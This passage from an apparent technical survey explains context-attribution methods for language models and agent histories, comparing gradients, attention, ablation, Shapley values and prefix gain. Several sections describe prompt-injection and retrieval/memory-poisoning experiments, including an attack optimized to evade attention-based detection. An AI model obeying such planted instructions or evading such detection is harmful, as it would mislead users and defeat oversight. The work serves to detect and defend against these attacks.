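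The total relevance isn't always conserved either. In vision models, *HiLRP* (2026) found that AttnLRP's softmax rule kept only 0.29 of the relevance, compared with 0.82 when the attention weights were treated as constants. The softmax rule did produce sharper maps that located objects better. When relevance is lost, the scores may still rank the inputs usefully, but they no longer add up to the logit.

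For text, the evidence on the two variants is mixed. A study by You and colleagues of sentiment classification with BERT, an older and smaller model, found that CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out better than AttnLRP did, mainly because of the middle and late layers. AttnLRP does better on tests that insert or delete tokens in order of their scores. A related method by Jantsch and colleagues lets the analyst divide the weight between the paths that carry content and those that control attention and gating. Input scores were best with 50% to 70% of the weight on the content paths. The method scored 28.09, 74.78 and 30.17 on the three tasks in the table above, well ahead of integrated gradients, though its developers ran the test themselves.

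Tan and colleagues compared both variants with the plain gradient on 60 randomly chosen failures from their four benchmarks. For each failure, they masked the highest-ranked input tokens until the wrong token was no longer the model's top prediction.

| Method | Fix rate | Average tokens masked | Score held by top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 100% | 1.7 | 52% |
| CP-LRP | 100% | 2.0 | 51% |
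| Gradient | 96.7% | 3.7 | 44% |

A "fix" here means only that a different token ranked first. That token could also be wrong, and the model need not finish the task. The fix rates differ by two failures out of 60, so the number of masked tokens is more informative. Tan and colleagues had to mask about twice as many tokens when they used the gradient's ranking. They consider their approach compatible with both forms of LRP, since either one worked.

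They also looked at the failure where a model used a comma in an itinerary that was supposed to have none. The gradient gave its highest scores to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while both LRP variants gave more weight to "not allowed" and "commas". This makes the LRP scores more plausible, but the masking test is still better evidence of influence.

### Attention weights as scores

Attention weights look like attribution scores already, since they are positive and each head's weights add up to 1 over the text it can read. The simplest method averages them over all heads, all layers and all tokens of the output:

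a(i) = 1/(L · H · |Y|) · Σ A(l, h, yⱼ, xᵢ)

L is the number of layers, H the number of heads per layer, |Y| the number of tokens in the output, and A the weight that head h in layer l gives to input token xᵢ at output token yⱼ. The sum runs over all layers, heads and output tokens. A message's score is the average or the sum of its tokens' scores.

There are good reasons to doubt such scores. A head can give a high weight to a position whose value vector is almost zero, so that little passes through. Attention also mixes information between positions at every layer. By the upper layers, the vector stored at a full stop may summarize the sentence before it, and a high weight there is then weak evidence that the full stop itself matters. Attention rollout is meant to account for this mixing by multiplying the weight matrices of successive layers, but it still leaves out the values and everything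 outside attention. In the tests by Jantsch and colleagues, rollout scored 2.46, 28.85 and 7.14 on the three tasks. Plain averaging scored 19.21, 72.40 and 11.53, better than integrated gradients on all three.

The doubts led to a dispute in 2019. Most of the experiments at the time used recurrent networks with a single attention layer. Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights don't explain a model's output. They found that the weights correlated poorly with gradients and other measures of importance, and that they could often change the weights drastically while the output stayed nearly the same. If two very different sets of weights lead to the same answer, it is hard to see how either could be the reason for it.

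Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had picked the alternative weights separately for each example while freezing the rest of the network, so no trained model had produced those weights. A trained network learns its attention together with its other parameters. They also argued that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

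The reply rebuts the argument from alternative weights. The poor correlation between attention weights and gradients is also weak evidence against attention, since saturation can make the gradient wrong. But none of this shows that attention weights predict what would happen if part of the input were removed. Serrano and Smith (2019) came closer to testing that by setting attention weights to zero. They found that the size of a weight predicted the effect, but gradients predicted it better.

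### Learning which heads to use

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, turned the dispute into a prediction problem. Their method, AT2, treats each head's attention as a possible clue and learns from ablations how much each clue is worth. The score of a source s, which may be a token or a sentence, is

score(s) = Σ θ(l, h) · a(l, h, s)

where a(l, h, s) is the attention that s receives from one head, summed over the tokens of s and averaged over the output. Each head has one coefficient θ, and all the coefficients start out equal, which reproduces plain averaging.

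To train the coefficients, they took 2,000 examples and made 32 ablated versions of each, omitting each source with probability one half. They then adjusted θ to maximize the correlation between the summed scores of the remaining sources and the logit-scaled probability of the original output. Training takes about 64,000 forward passes, but the coefficients then work for new texts without further ablation.

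One example shows why the heads need different coefficients. A model read a report of an American football game and was asked about a kicker's shortest field goal. Its answer mentioned his three distances of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to those numbers in the report, but two other heads attended to apparently unrelated words. The average over all heads gave the top score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

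AT2 did better than plain averaging and gradients on question answering, on summarization, and when the sources included a reasoning model's own intermediate thoughts. It performed about as well as fitting a new set of scores to many ablations of each example. Plain averaging worked reasonably well for Llama-3.1-8B but poorly for Phi-3.5-mini, while AT2 worked for both. Coefficients trained on a general set of instructions did about as well as coefficients trained on the task itself. All the tests measured how well scores predict ablation effects, which AT2 was trained to predict, so its lead over gradients comes partly from that training.

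In the 2019 dispute, Jain and Wallace were right that one can't simply read influence off attention weights. The weights do contain information about influence, but an analyst needs ablations to find out which heads carry it. AT2 can work as long as the weights vary with the effects of removal, even if they don't cause anything. That relation may not hold for texts unlike the training examples, and an agent history, with its tool calls and long stretches of the model's own writing, is unlike most of those examples.

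### When several passages say the same thing

In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) look for texts that an attacker has planted in a long context, using a method that deals directly with repeated information. They noticed that attention spreads out when several texts push the model towards the same output. The softmax causes this, because m tokens that a head scores equally receive equal weights of at most 1/m each. In the refund example, T and S would compete in this way. Neither drops to zero as it does with the gradient, but each may get half the attention it would have received alone.

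AttnTrace therefore draws 30 random subsets, each with 40% of the texts, and runs the model on each subset followed by the original output. It then averages each text's attention scores over the runs. When T is in a subset, S is missing about 60% of the time. If a copy receives attention a when it appears alone and a/2 when both copies appear, T's average over the runs that include it is 0.8a, compared with 0.5a in the full context. This makes AttnTrace partly an ablation method, although it measures attention in the shortened contexts rather than the probability of the output.

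Wang and colleagues also changed the pooling. They observed that attention within a text concentrates on a few tokens, often full stops, and that the weights on the other tokens are mostly noise. They therefore average only the five highest attention weights, so a text's length doesn't dilute its score.

In the main tests, each method named five texts, and precision is the share of those that were planted. The injection tests hid an instruction at five places in a long document, telling the model to give a certain wrong answer. The corruption tests added five false passages per question to a database, and the system retrieved 50 texts from it.

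| Method | Injection (MuSiQue) | Corruption (NQ) | Corruption (HotpotQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Plain average of attention | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Wang and colleagues blame the gradient's poor result on noise in long contexts. Saturation probably contributes too, because weakening one of five copies of an instruction should hardly matter. Leave-one-out, which uses no gradients, also did badly on the injection test, with a precision of 0.17.

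AT2 did better than plain averaging on injection but worse on corruption. Wang and colleagues suggest that attention had spread over the planted texts and that the useful heads differ between tasks. Pooling may also contribute to the difference, because AT2 sums attention over a text's tokens, while their plain average divides by length. This matters little in the injection test, which cut the document into 100-word pieces, but retrieved passages may differ in length.

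The AttnTrace paper also tests the method against a planted text optimized to produce the wrong answer while attracting little attention. With an optimized opening, the attack worked in 94% of cases, and AttnTrace found the text every time the attack succeeded. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights directly, which someone who controls only part of the input can't do. The result is encouraging, but a better optimizer might evade detection.

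For outputs from closed models, AttnTrace uses Llama-3.1-8B's attention as a proxy. In an injection test with three copies of the instruction, it found 92% of the planted texts behind GPT-4o-mini's wrong answers and 91% of those behind GPT-4.1-mini's. These texts contain the wrong answer and an instruction to give it, so almost any model would connect them with the output. By contrast, an agent's decision to cancel a booking may depend on a policy clause that Llama would have interpreted differently.

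## Removing parts of the context

Ablation removes whole units of the context and reruns the model on what remains, whereas a gradient estimates the effect of a tiny change in a unit. Ablation takes only forward passes and works with any model that returns log-probabilities for a supplied text. The analyst has to decide which units to remove together and what to put in their place, and both choices can change the ranking of the units.

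### One unit at a time

Leave-one-out removes one unit from the full context, puts it back, and moves on to the next. For a unit u, a context C and a target y, the score is

drop(u) = log p(y | C) − log p(y | C without u)

A negative score means the unit made the target less likely. Scoring a context of n units takes n + 1 forward passes, although shortcuts such as those in AttriBoT reduce the computation.

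In the refund example, removing the policy P lowers the log-probability from −2 to −4, so P scores 2. Removing only the tool result T or only the summary S leaves the log-probability at −2, so each scores 0, although together they supply 5 of the 7 points that the context adds.

The gradient gave the same three numbers because the formula for this example is linear in each message when the other two stay fixed. In a real network the two methods can disagree. When the model is nearly certain of `X7`, the gradient almost vanishes, but leave-one-out still detects the effect of the customer's first message. It misses T and S because when either one is removed, the other makes up for it.

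The zero for T is correct, but it means only that removing T while keeping S word for word would not have made the call less likely. Removing T and S together lowers the call's log-probability by 5, which reveals the effect of the fact they share. But an analyst doesn't know in advance which messages overlap, and a history of 40 messages has 780 pairs and 9,880 triples to test.

What a model learned in training can act as another copy of information in the context. If it learned that airlines refund insured bookings, removing the policy may barely change its output, even though the policy justifies the refund. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) fine-tuned models on a collection of cybersecurity texts and compared the rankings from four attribution methods before and after fine-tuning. For Llama 3 8B, the agreement was between 0.36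 and 0.43 on a scale that gives most weight to the top positions, where 1 means identical rankings.

They count this as a failure because a passage contains the same useful facts whether or not the model has learned them. This judges the score by whether the passage supports the answer. But if the model no longer depends on the passage, a lower score is faithful. Fine-tuning can also change a model in other ways, so the learned facts may not explain all of the disagreement. Either way, a score near zero doesn't show that a passage is irrelevant to the answer.

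### A unit on its own

One can also ask how far a unit gets without the others. Qian and colleagues call this the hold score and compare the unit alone with the full context:

hold(u) = log p(y | u) − log p(y | C)

The drop measures whether the unit is necessary, and the hold measures whether it is sufficient. Qian and colleagues add the two.

| Message | Drop | Hold | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | −5 | −3 |
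| T | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| S | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Leave-one-out ranked P first, but the sum ranks it last. The sums are negative because the hold subtracts the log-probability under the full context, not because the messages counted against the refund. Subtracting the log-probability with no messages instead would raise every sum by 7, to 4, 5 and 5, without changing the ranking.

Qian and colleagues use these scores to rank the sentences inside a message they have already identified as important. They compute each drop using only the history up to that message, so a later restatement can't hide the effect of the original. If T came before S in the refund history, T's drop would be 5 under this rule, while S's would still be 0.

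They tested the sum on eight agent histories they had built themselves. Five people marked the sentences most likely to have led to each action, and only sentences marked by all five counted as correct. The sum ranked a correct sentence first in 94% of cases, compared with 81% for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. This lead is weak evidence because there were so few histories, and because the labels reflect what people found convincing, which may not be what caused the action.

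The hold score fails when an output needs several units together. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that reads "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie", and answers that Alice is taller than Charlie. Neither sentence supports the answer alone, so both get poor hold scores, whereas leave-one-out gives both a high score. Leave-one-out works in such cases but fails when any one of the units would be enough, which is where the hold score works.

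The two properties also differ in practice. Trinh and colleagues measured both as shares of the accuracy gained by adding the full context. For Llama 3 8B, the passage ranked highest by the method TokenShapley recovered 46% of that gain on its own, but removing it from the full context lost only 6%.

### Fitting scores to many random removals

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removes about half the context at a time and uses regression to work out which parts mattered. It has four steps:

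1. Split the context into units, usually sentences.
2. Draw random subsets, keeping each unit with probability one half.
3. Run the model on each subset, followed by the recorded response, and compute the response's probability p.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts log(p / (1 − p)) from which units were present. The fitted weights are the scores.

The last step applies the logit transformation because a linear model can predict any number, while a probability must lie between 0 and 1. For unlikely outputs, the logit is close to the log-probability. For example, the refund's log-probability of −2 corresponds to a logit of −1.85.

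The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. It chooses an intercept b and weights w to minimize

Σᵢ (gᵢ − b − Σⱼ wⱼvᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

Here gᵢ is the logit for subset i, vᵢⱼ is 1 if subset i contains unit j and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty reflects an assumption that most units don't matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this assumption by removing sentences one at a time and counting those that changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more. They usually found only a few, even in long contexts.

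Because of this sparsity, the method can use fewer runs than there are units. In theory, the number of runs it needs grows with k log d, where d is the number of units and k is the number that matter. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, two of which had most of the influence on the response. The same runs can be used to attribute every statement in the response, since each run gives a probability for every response token.

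Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three benchmarks for summarization and question answering. They measured how much the response's probability fell when they removed the top-ranked sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effect of new random removals. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradients and semantic similarity. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing each sentence alone, so no method can beat it at finding the single sentence whose removal lowers the probability most. ContextCite's fitted scores can do better only when several sentences are removed together. The scores predicted the effects of removals less well when the units were single words, perhaps because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

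ContextCite was also tested on documents with planted instructions, to see whether it would rank those instructions first. It did so in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, and in 90% and 85% of cases in two small sets of attacks on Phi-3-mini. In one of the misses, the planted text was meant to make the model refuse to summarize an article about Tupper Lake in New York. The model did refuse, but ContextCite gave its top score to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model also refused to summarize the article without the planted text, so the scores were probably right.

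A linear model can't represent two copies of one fact, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge. If we fit one to all eight rows of the refund table without a penalty, using the log-probability in place of the logit, P, T and S get weights of 2, 2.5 and 2.5. T's weight is the average log-probability of the four rows that contain it (−3) minus the average of the four that don't (−5.5). The ranking is sensible, but the model's predictions are off by 1.25 on every row. It predicts −0.75 for the full context, where the table has −2. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest leaving a few random removals out of the fit and checking the predictions against them, which would reveal this kind of error.

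### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Let N be the set of all n units and v(R) the target's log-probability when only the units in R are present. The Shapley value of a unit u is

φ(u) = Σ over R ⊆ N∖{u} of |R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n! · [v(R ∪ {u}) − v(R)]

The bracketed term is the gain from adding u to a subset R that lacks it. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the units in R come before u. The Shapley value is therefore the average gain from adding u when the units arrive in random order. The order determines only which units are present at each stage, and those units keep their recorded positions in the text.

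In the refund example, T comes before S in half of all orders and adds 5. In the other half it comes after S and adds nothing, so its Shapley value is 2.5. S has the same value. P always adds 2, so its value is 2. Shapley values always sum to the full effect of the context, which here is 7.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires all 2ⁿ subsets of the n units, so analysts sample random orders, add one unit at a time, and average each unit's gain. Each order takes about one run per unit. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies this method to the actions of many agents over many steps.

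Shapley and the linear fit agree on the refund example because no more than two messages overlap. Suppose instead that the insurance fact appears in m messages, any one of which is enough. A copy adds 5 only when it is added before all the others, which happens with probability 1/m in a random order. In a random half of the context, the other copies are all absent with probability 1/2 to the power m − 1, which is much smaller when m is large.

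| Number of copies | Leave-one-out | Linear fit | Shapley | Gain from one copy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.31 | 1 | 5 |

P scores 2 in every row and under every method. With three copies, P already ranks above each copy under both the linear fit and Shapley. The copies' Shapley scores still add up to 5, so an analyst who recognizes the copies as one fact can recover its full score. Under the linear fit, their scores add up to less than 5, and the LASSO penalty may push the small weights to zero.

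Kernel SHAP changes the weights on the subsets so that the regression estimates Shapley values. It gives the most weight to subsets that keep almost everything or almost nothing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that their own equal weighting identified more influential sentences than Kernel SHAP, particularly when they used few runs.

### Searching a long context

TracLLM searches for the K most influential texts without scoring all of them separately. It splits the context in half repeatedly until there are more than K groups, and scores each group as a unit. It keeps the K best groups, splits each in half, scores the new groups, and continues until every group contains one text. With 200 texts and K = 5, the search starts with eight groups of 25 and reaches single texts in the sixth round of scoring, with at most ten groups per round. If the group containing a decisive text scores badly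 in an early round, the search discards that text and doesn't return to it.

Any attribution method can score the groups. Wang and colleagues use leave-one-out, each group alone, and Shapley with 20 random orders, and take the highest of the three scores as a text's final score. They also changed the Shapley average to include only the largest 20% of a group's gains. In the refund example, this would give T and S about 5 each and P 2. The scores no longer sum to 7, but repeated facts don't rank lower because of the repetition. Even with five copies, each copy comes first in about a fifth of the orders, so its largest gains still average close to 5.

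They tested TracLLM with the same two kinds of attack as in the AttnTrace experiments, with five planted texts and five guesses per method. The table shows the share of correct guesses for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Injection (MuSiQue) | Injection (NarrativeQA) | Corruption (NQ) | Corruption (HotpotQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Shapley | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
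| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Each text alone | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

Most planted texts could produce the wrong answer alone, so this is like the case of five copies, and the methods rank roughly as expected from the previous table. Leave-one-out fails. Scoring each text alone does nearly as well as TracLLM, and on MuSiQue it takes 4 seconds per output compared with TracLLM's 404.

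Shapley's result depends heavily on the number of sampled orders. Wang and colleagues used only five in the injection tests, to keep its running time close to TracLLM's. With five copies, each comes first among them in a fifth of all orders, so it has a 67% chance of coming first at least once in five sampled orders. This is close to Shapley's precision of 0.68 on MuSiQue. With 20 orders the chance is 99%, and Shapley's precision rose to 0.95, but it took more than four times as long as TracLLM. TracLLM's advantage over Shapley is therefore mostly speed.

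TracLLM's advantage over scoring each text on its own appears when the answer depends on several texts together. Wang and colleagues planted one text that gave Bob's favourite phrase as "No idea", and another telling the model to answer with Bob's favourite phrase. With GPT-4o-mini, scoring each text on its own found 14% of the planted texts, while TracLLM found 95%. They had no probabilities for this model, so they measured how similar its new answers were to the original one.

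Removing the texts the search found usually stopped the attack. With three planted instructions, removing TracLLM's top five texts reduced the attack's success rate on MuSiQue from 77% to 3%. In another test, an agent for medical records drew on a memory of 50 past cases, three of them poisoned, and removing the top five reduced one attack's success rate from 93% to zero. When a context contains more than K planted texts, Wang and colleagues remove the first K, search again, and repeat until the output changes. The same loop would find both T and S, since removing either one makes the other necessary.

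TracLLM provably finds every responsible text if the search uses exact Shapley values, K is large enough to include all the responsible texts, and the output either requires all of them or appears whenever at least one is present. The guarantee doesn't cover mixtures of these last two cases, such as when an agent needs the policy and either of two proofs of insurance. Such mixtures are probably common in agent histories.

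### What to leave in the gap

So far, "removing" a unit has meant deleting its tokens. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe deletion as a design choice and mention using a placeholder instead. Deletion also involves smaller decisions. For example, when documents had titles, they kept a title as long as at least one sentence under it remained.

Deletion shortens the context and shifts everything after the gap to earlier positions. Masking leaves the tokens in place but prevents the model from attending to them. If the mask applies only to the target's tokens, information from T can still reach them through the vectors of later messages, which the model computed while attending to T. Masking T for every later position prevents this, although the text of S still states the same fact.

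A mask can also be partial. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) treat the presence of each token as a continuous variable and expand the target's score as a Taylor series around the full context. The gradient gives the first-order term, and they estimate the higher-order terms using random directions. Estimating all leave-one-out values within an error ε takes on the order of √(log(1/ε))/ε evaluations, regardless of context length, though each evaluation takes more work than a forward pass. The result requires the higher-order terms to shrink quickly. Liaw and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to partially remove a token and that some ways would break this condition. They gradually mask attention, and their experiments on a one-billion-parameter model were consistent with the condition.

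Replacing part of the context with neutral filler preserves the structure of the conversation. For example, the analyst can replace T with "[result unavailable]", or a customer's message with "Hello". But no filler is completely neutral. "[result unavailable]" may prompt the agent to repeat the lookup, which would make the recorded refund less likely for a reason unrelated to insurance.

The last option is a plausible replacement, such as a tool result stating that the booking is not insured. Deleting T shows what the agent would do without the lookup, while this replacement shows what it would do if the lookup had returned the opposite result. The replacement may have a much larger effect. For messages that the agent wrote, the replacement can come from a model. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) distinguishes three sources. Comparison with a random action shows how much better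 the agent did than chance, comparison with an action from a fixed reference agent shows the improvement over that agent, and comparison with a new draw from the same agent shows whether this particular action mattered relative to what the agent usually does. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses the new draw as its basic intervention and then lets the agent continue.

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, rejects deletion because it puts the agent in situations it would not normally meet, and redraws actions from the agent's model instead. But if the agent would write the same message every time, the new draw equals the old one and the measured effect is exactly zero, even if the message was decisive. Mahale therefore reports with each score how often the redraw changed the action. Customers' messages and tool results can't be redrawn because they don't come from the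 agent's model, so someone has to write a replacement or take one from another history.

### Edited agent histories

Removing a sentence from a document usually does little damage, because the result is still a recognizable document and models are trained on plenty of incomplete text. An agent history has a stricter structure, and removing one message can break it.

Deleting a tool call leaves its result without a request. Deleting a customer's turn can leave two assistant turns in a row, which may be rare in the model's training conversations. Some chat templates also raise an error when roles don't alternate. Even if the order of roles is intact, later messages may refer to deleted text. If a customer's confirmation is deleted, an agent that later writes "as you confirmed above" seems to be making things up, and the model predicts the next action from that odd record.

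The drop in log-probability then has two possible causes, the lost information and the damaged structure, and leave-one-out combines them in one number. The damage could raise or lower the score. A result left without its call may make the model assign more probability to repeating the call, which lowers the probability of the recorded action and inflates the deleted message's score. A gap could also make the model rely more heavily on the remaining messages, which would hide a real effect.

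Mahale uses a simulated chain of four steps, with no language model, to show how unlikely a record can become. The last step copies the outcome of an earlier retrieval 90% of the time. When he changes the retrieval's outcome but keeps the last step at its recorded value, the chain would have produced that value only about 10% of the time. The refund history has the same problem when T changes and S stays. If the tool result shows that the booking is not insured, the agent would seldom summarize it as insured.

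An unlikely record doesn't necessarily produce a misleading score. *The Trace Is the State* (2026), which studies teams of agents, distinguishes how far an empty message shifts what later agents read from how much that shift distorts the measured reward. The paper treats the amount of distortion as a question for experiment.

In some experiments, models evidently cope with having their own reasoning cut. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) kept only the earlier reasoning in a history and measured how far the average log-probability of later recorded actions fell. When the drop was small, the agent usually still produced the recorded action when it ran on the shortened history. It did so less often when the drop was larger. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), an agent's average reward on 80 tasks rose from 0.627 to 0.718 when all its past thinking was deleted. However, these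 cuts leave the tool calls, results and customer turns in order, so they are much less disruptive than removing one of those messages.

Removing more units does more damage to the history. Leave-one-out breaks it in one place. ContextCite's random halves separate a tool call from its result half of the time, and in a history with ten such pairs, only about one random subset in a thousand splits none of them. The hold score removes even more. If "alone" also excludes the system prompt and the tool definitions, the score may mostly reflect whether a message happens to show the format of a tool call. The methods that handle repeated facts best therefore also produce the histories least like any the agent could have had.

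Deleting larger units prevents some of this. Chen and colleagues compute leave-one-out by deleting one component from the full history that precedes the action. If a tool call and its result form a single unit, deleting it can't leave a result without its call. The system prompt and tool definitions can stay in place throughout, as the rest of the history did in the refund table.

A customer's turn is harder to delete as part of a pair, because the analyst may want to score the reply separately. Replacing the turn with filler is a useful check. Suppose deleting the customer's confirmation lowers the log-probability of `cancel` by 3, while replacing it with "Thanks for your help so far" lowers it by only 2. Neither version contains the confirmation, so the extra drop of 1 may come from the two assistant turns that deletion leaves next to each other, or from the filler, if its politeness makes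 the customer sound as if they have agreed. Trying several fillers would help distinguish these explanations, though each one needs another forward pass.

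## Tracking likelihood as the context is revealed

Calling only one family "likelihood methods" can mislead, because leave-one-out, ContextCite and Shapley values all measure the target's log-probability. The methods in this section differ from ablation in that they start near the beginning of the history and add units in the order they occurred, rather than removing units from the full history.

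### Prefix gain

The analyst places the recorded action directly after the first message and computes its log-probability, then does the same after the first two messages, and continues until the full history is in place. With C₁ … Cₙ for the messages and y for the action:

ψᵢ = log p(y | C₁ … Cᵢ)

gain(i) = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁

A message has a positive gain if it makes the action more likely than the earlier messages did alone. Qian and colleagues call this temporal gain, Chen and colleagues call it incremental attribution, and Liu and colleagues call it PrefixDelta. In the refund example, the policy P comes first, then the tool result T, then the agent's summary S.

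| Message added | Log-probability before | Log-probability after | Prefix gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | −9 | −7 | 2 |
| T | −7 | −2 | 5 |
| S | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The gains add up to 7, the full effect of the three messages. This holds for any history, because the sum telescopes:

(ψ₁ − ψ₀) + (ψ₂ − ψ₁) + … + (ψₙ − ψₙ₋₁) = ψₙ − ψ₀

Each value between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Leave-one-out has no such cancellation, and in this example its scores add up to only 2.

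If the starting point ψ₀ is computed with no context, the model has never seen the agent's tools, so a call to one of them is extremely unlikely. The system prompt, which usually lists the tools, would then get an enormous gain for introducing their names. Qian and colleagues define the gain from the second message onwards, which makes the first message the starting point. This avoids the problem, but a policy in the system prompt then gets no score of its own.

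A message's prefix gain equals its leave-one-out score in a history that stops right after it. The two scores are therefore identical for the last message before the action, which is why S gets zero from both. T has a prefix gain of 5 but a leave-one-out score of 0 because S makes up for T's absence only in the full history.

Stopping the history early also distorts it less than deleting text from the middle. Every prefix is a real part of the conversation, and no later message refers to deleted text. The only artificial join is between the prefix and the action. That join can still be awkward, because if a prefix ends with a tool call, the refund call follows before the first call has returned anything. Chen and colleagues prevent this by treating a call and its result as one unit.

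### Credit depends on the order

A Shapley value averages a message's gain over all possible orders, while prefix gain uses only the recorded order. When two messages state the same fact, prefix gain therefore assigns all the credit to the first. When an action needs both messages, it assigns all the credit to the second, because the first has no effect without it. The table compares the two cases, each with a combined effect of 5.

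| Method | First copy | Second copy | First of two needed messages | Second of two needed messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix gain | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Shapley | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Tracking likelihood this way can understate the effect of policies, as the right half of the table shows. A rule that allows refunds on insured bookings may not change the refund's probability until a message establishes that the booking is insured. Because the rule comes near the start of the history, before that message, the method attributes their combined effect to the message.

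The recorded order still has a good argument in its favor. The agent wrote S after reading T, so S could not have influenced T, and someone looking for the origin of the insurance fact should be sent to T. But the message that comes first is not necessarily the source. Suppose the customer mentions having bought insurance and the airline's record confirms it two messages later. If the model would issue the refund given either message alone, the customer's statement gets 5 and the record gets 0. An auditor could easily take that zero as evidence that the agent ignored the record.

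### Scoring an action before it is due

The main weakness of prefix gain is that most prefixes end before the agent would act. After a customer's greeting, for example, a sensible agent greets the customer back, so a refund call is very unlikely even if the policy and the booking record already justify one. A later message can then have a large gain just because it brings the conversation to the point where some action is the natural next step.

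Suppose the model opens every tool call with the same marker. The log-probability of a call then splits into two parts at that marker:

log p(this call) = log p(some call starts) + log p(this call, given that one starts)

The next table applies the split to the cancellation of booking X7, with invented numbers. The policy is the starting point, the customer's first message names the booking, the agent asks whether to go ahead, and the customer confirms.

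| Message added | Some call starts | This call, given a start | Total | Prefix gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | −6 | −10 | −16 | (start) |
| First message | −3 | −2 | −5 | 11 |
| Agent's question | −8 | −1 | −9 | −4 |
| Confirmation | −1 | −1 | −2 | 7 |

The agent's question gets a negative score because an agent that has just asked something should wait for the answer. The confirmation then adds 7 points, all in the first column, but 5 of them only reverse the drop caused by the question. Almost any reply would have recovered some of those points, because it would have been the agent's turn again.

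The 7 can still be correct, because if the policy requires consent, the confirmation is a reason for acting at that moment. But the score combines the effect of the customer's consent with the effect of the customer having replied at all. Replacing the confirmation with a refusal, or with a remark about the weather, would help to separate the two.

The split needs no extra runs. Someone who wants to know why the agent cancelled this booking can use the second column alone, which shows a gain of 8 for the first message and none for the confirmation. Another option is to track the contrast between two actions that would be due at the same time, such as granting or refusing the refund. This largely cancels the effect of timing.

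### Eight constructed histories

Qian and colleagues first select the messages with the largest prefix gains, then use the drop and hold scores to rank the sentences inside them. They tested this framework on eight histories, seven they designed themselves and one from GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants. Three focus on the agent's memory and five on its tools. Half show ordinary good behaviour, and half show problems that raise no error message. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct produced the histories and computed the scores, so the test involved no proxy model.

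In two of the problem cases, the top-ranked message is a plausible cause of the agent's behavior. In one, an agent set up to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The largest gain came at an earlier message in which the user described how an expensive laptop had paid for itself, and the top-ranked sentence in that message was about earning back $800 from freelance work. In the GAIA case, the agent wrongly answered "Belarus" to a question about the origin of an article. Its first web search had returned an unrelated title on Belarusian nation-building, and that search result ranked first, ahead of later messages in which the agent said it still didn't know.

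Other cases look more like the problem of timing. One agent read a memo and reported a new safe combination and a new meeting point. Both facts appeared only in the tool result, but the user's request had the largest gain and the tool result had the second largest. The request probably made most of the answer's wording predictable, so the tool result's gain came mainly from the few tokens that stated the facts. Qian and colleagues treat this ranking as a sign of a well-grounded answer, but it is a poor guide to where the combination came from.

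In another case, a customer reported heavy rain, and the agent updated its stored record of the weather and the risk, then moved a delivery from the front door to the garage. The agent's update ranked first, although the news of the rain had come from the customer. The customer's message should have ranked first if the update had only repeated that news, but the update also added a risk level and completed the step required before changing the location. Prefix gain can't separate the effect of repeating the news from the effects of these additions.

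The paper's only numerical test is of the second stage, and in it drop plus hold beat leave-one-out and ContextCite. Saliency ran out of memory on the long histories, so its result covers only the cases that finished and isn't comparable with the other methods' results.

The percentages in that test imply fewer than 20 scored messages, so drop plus hold led by about two messages. If two equally good methods disagreed on two messages, the same method would win both half the time. The test also scores sentences only within messages that the first stage selected. If prefix gain picked the wrong message, the annotators could still mark its best sentence, and the score would not reflect the mistake.

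The evidence for prefix gain here therefore comes from case studies that the framework's developers chose and interpreted. These cases show that prefix gain can produce a useful ranking, but not how often it does. In larger tests by Chen and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, it ranked the annotated source first less often overall than leave-one-out did.

### Averaging over every possible token

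A method from May 2026 takes the idea of likelihood further by treating the prompt, too, as text to which the model assigns a probability. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score a prompt token by asking how much less likely the response would be if nobody knew which token stood in that position:

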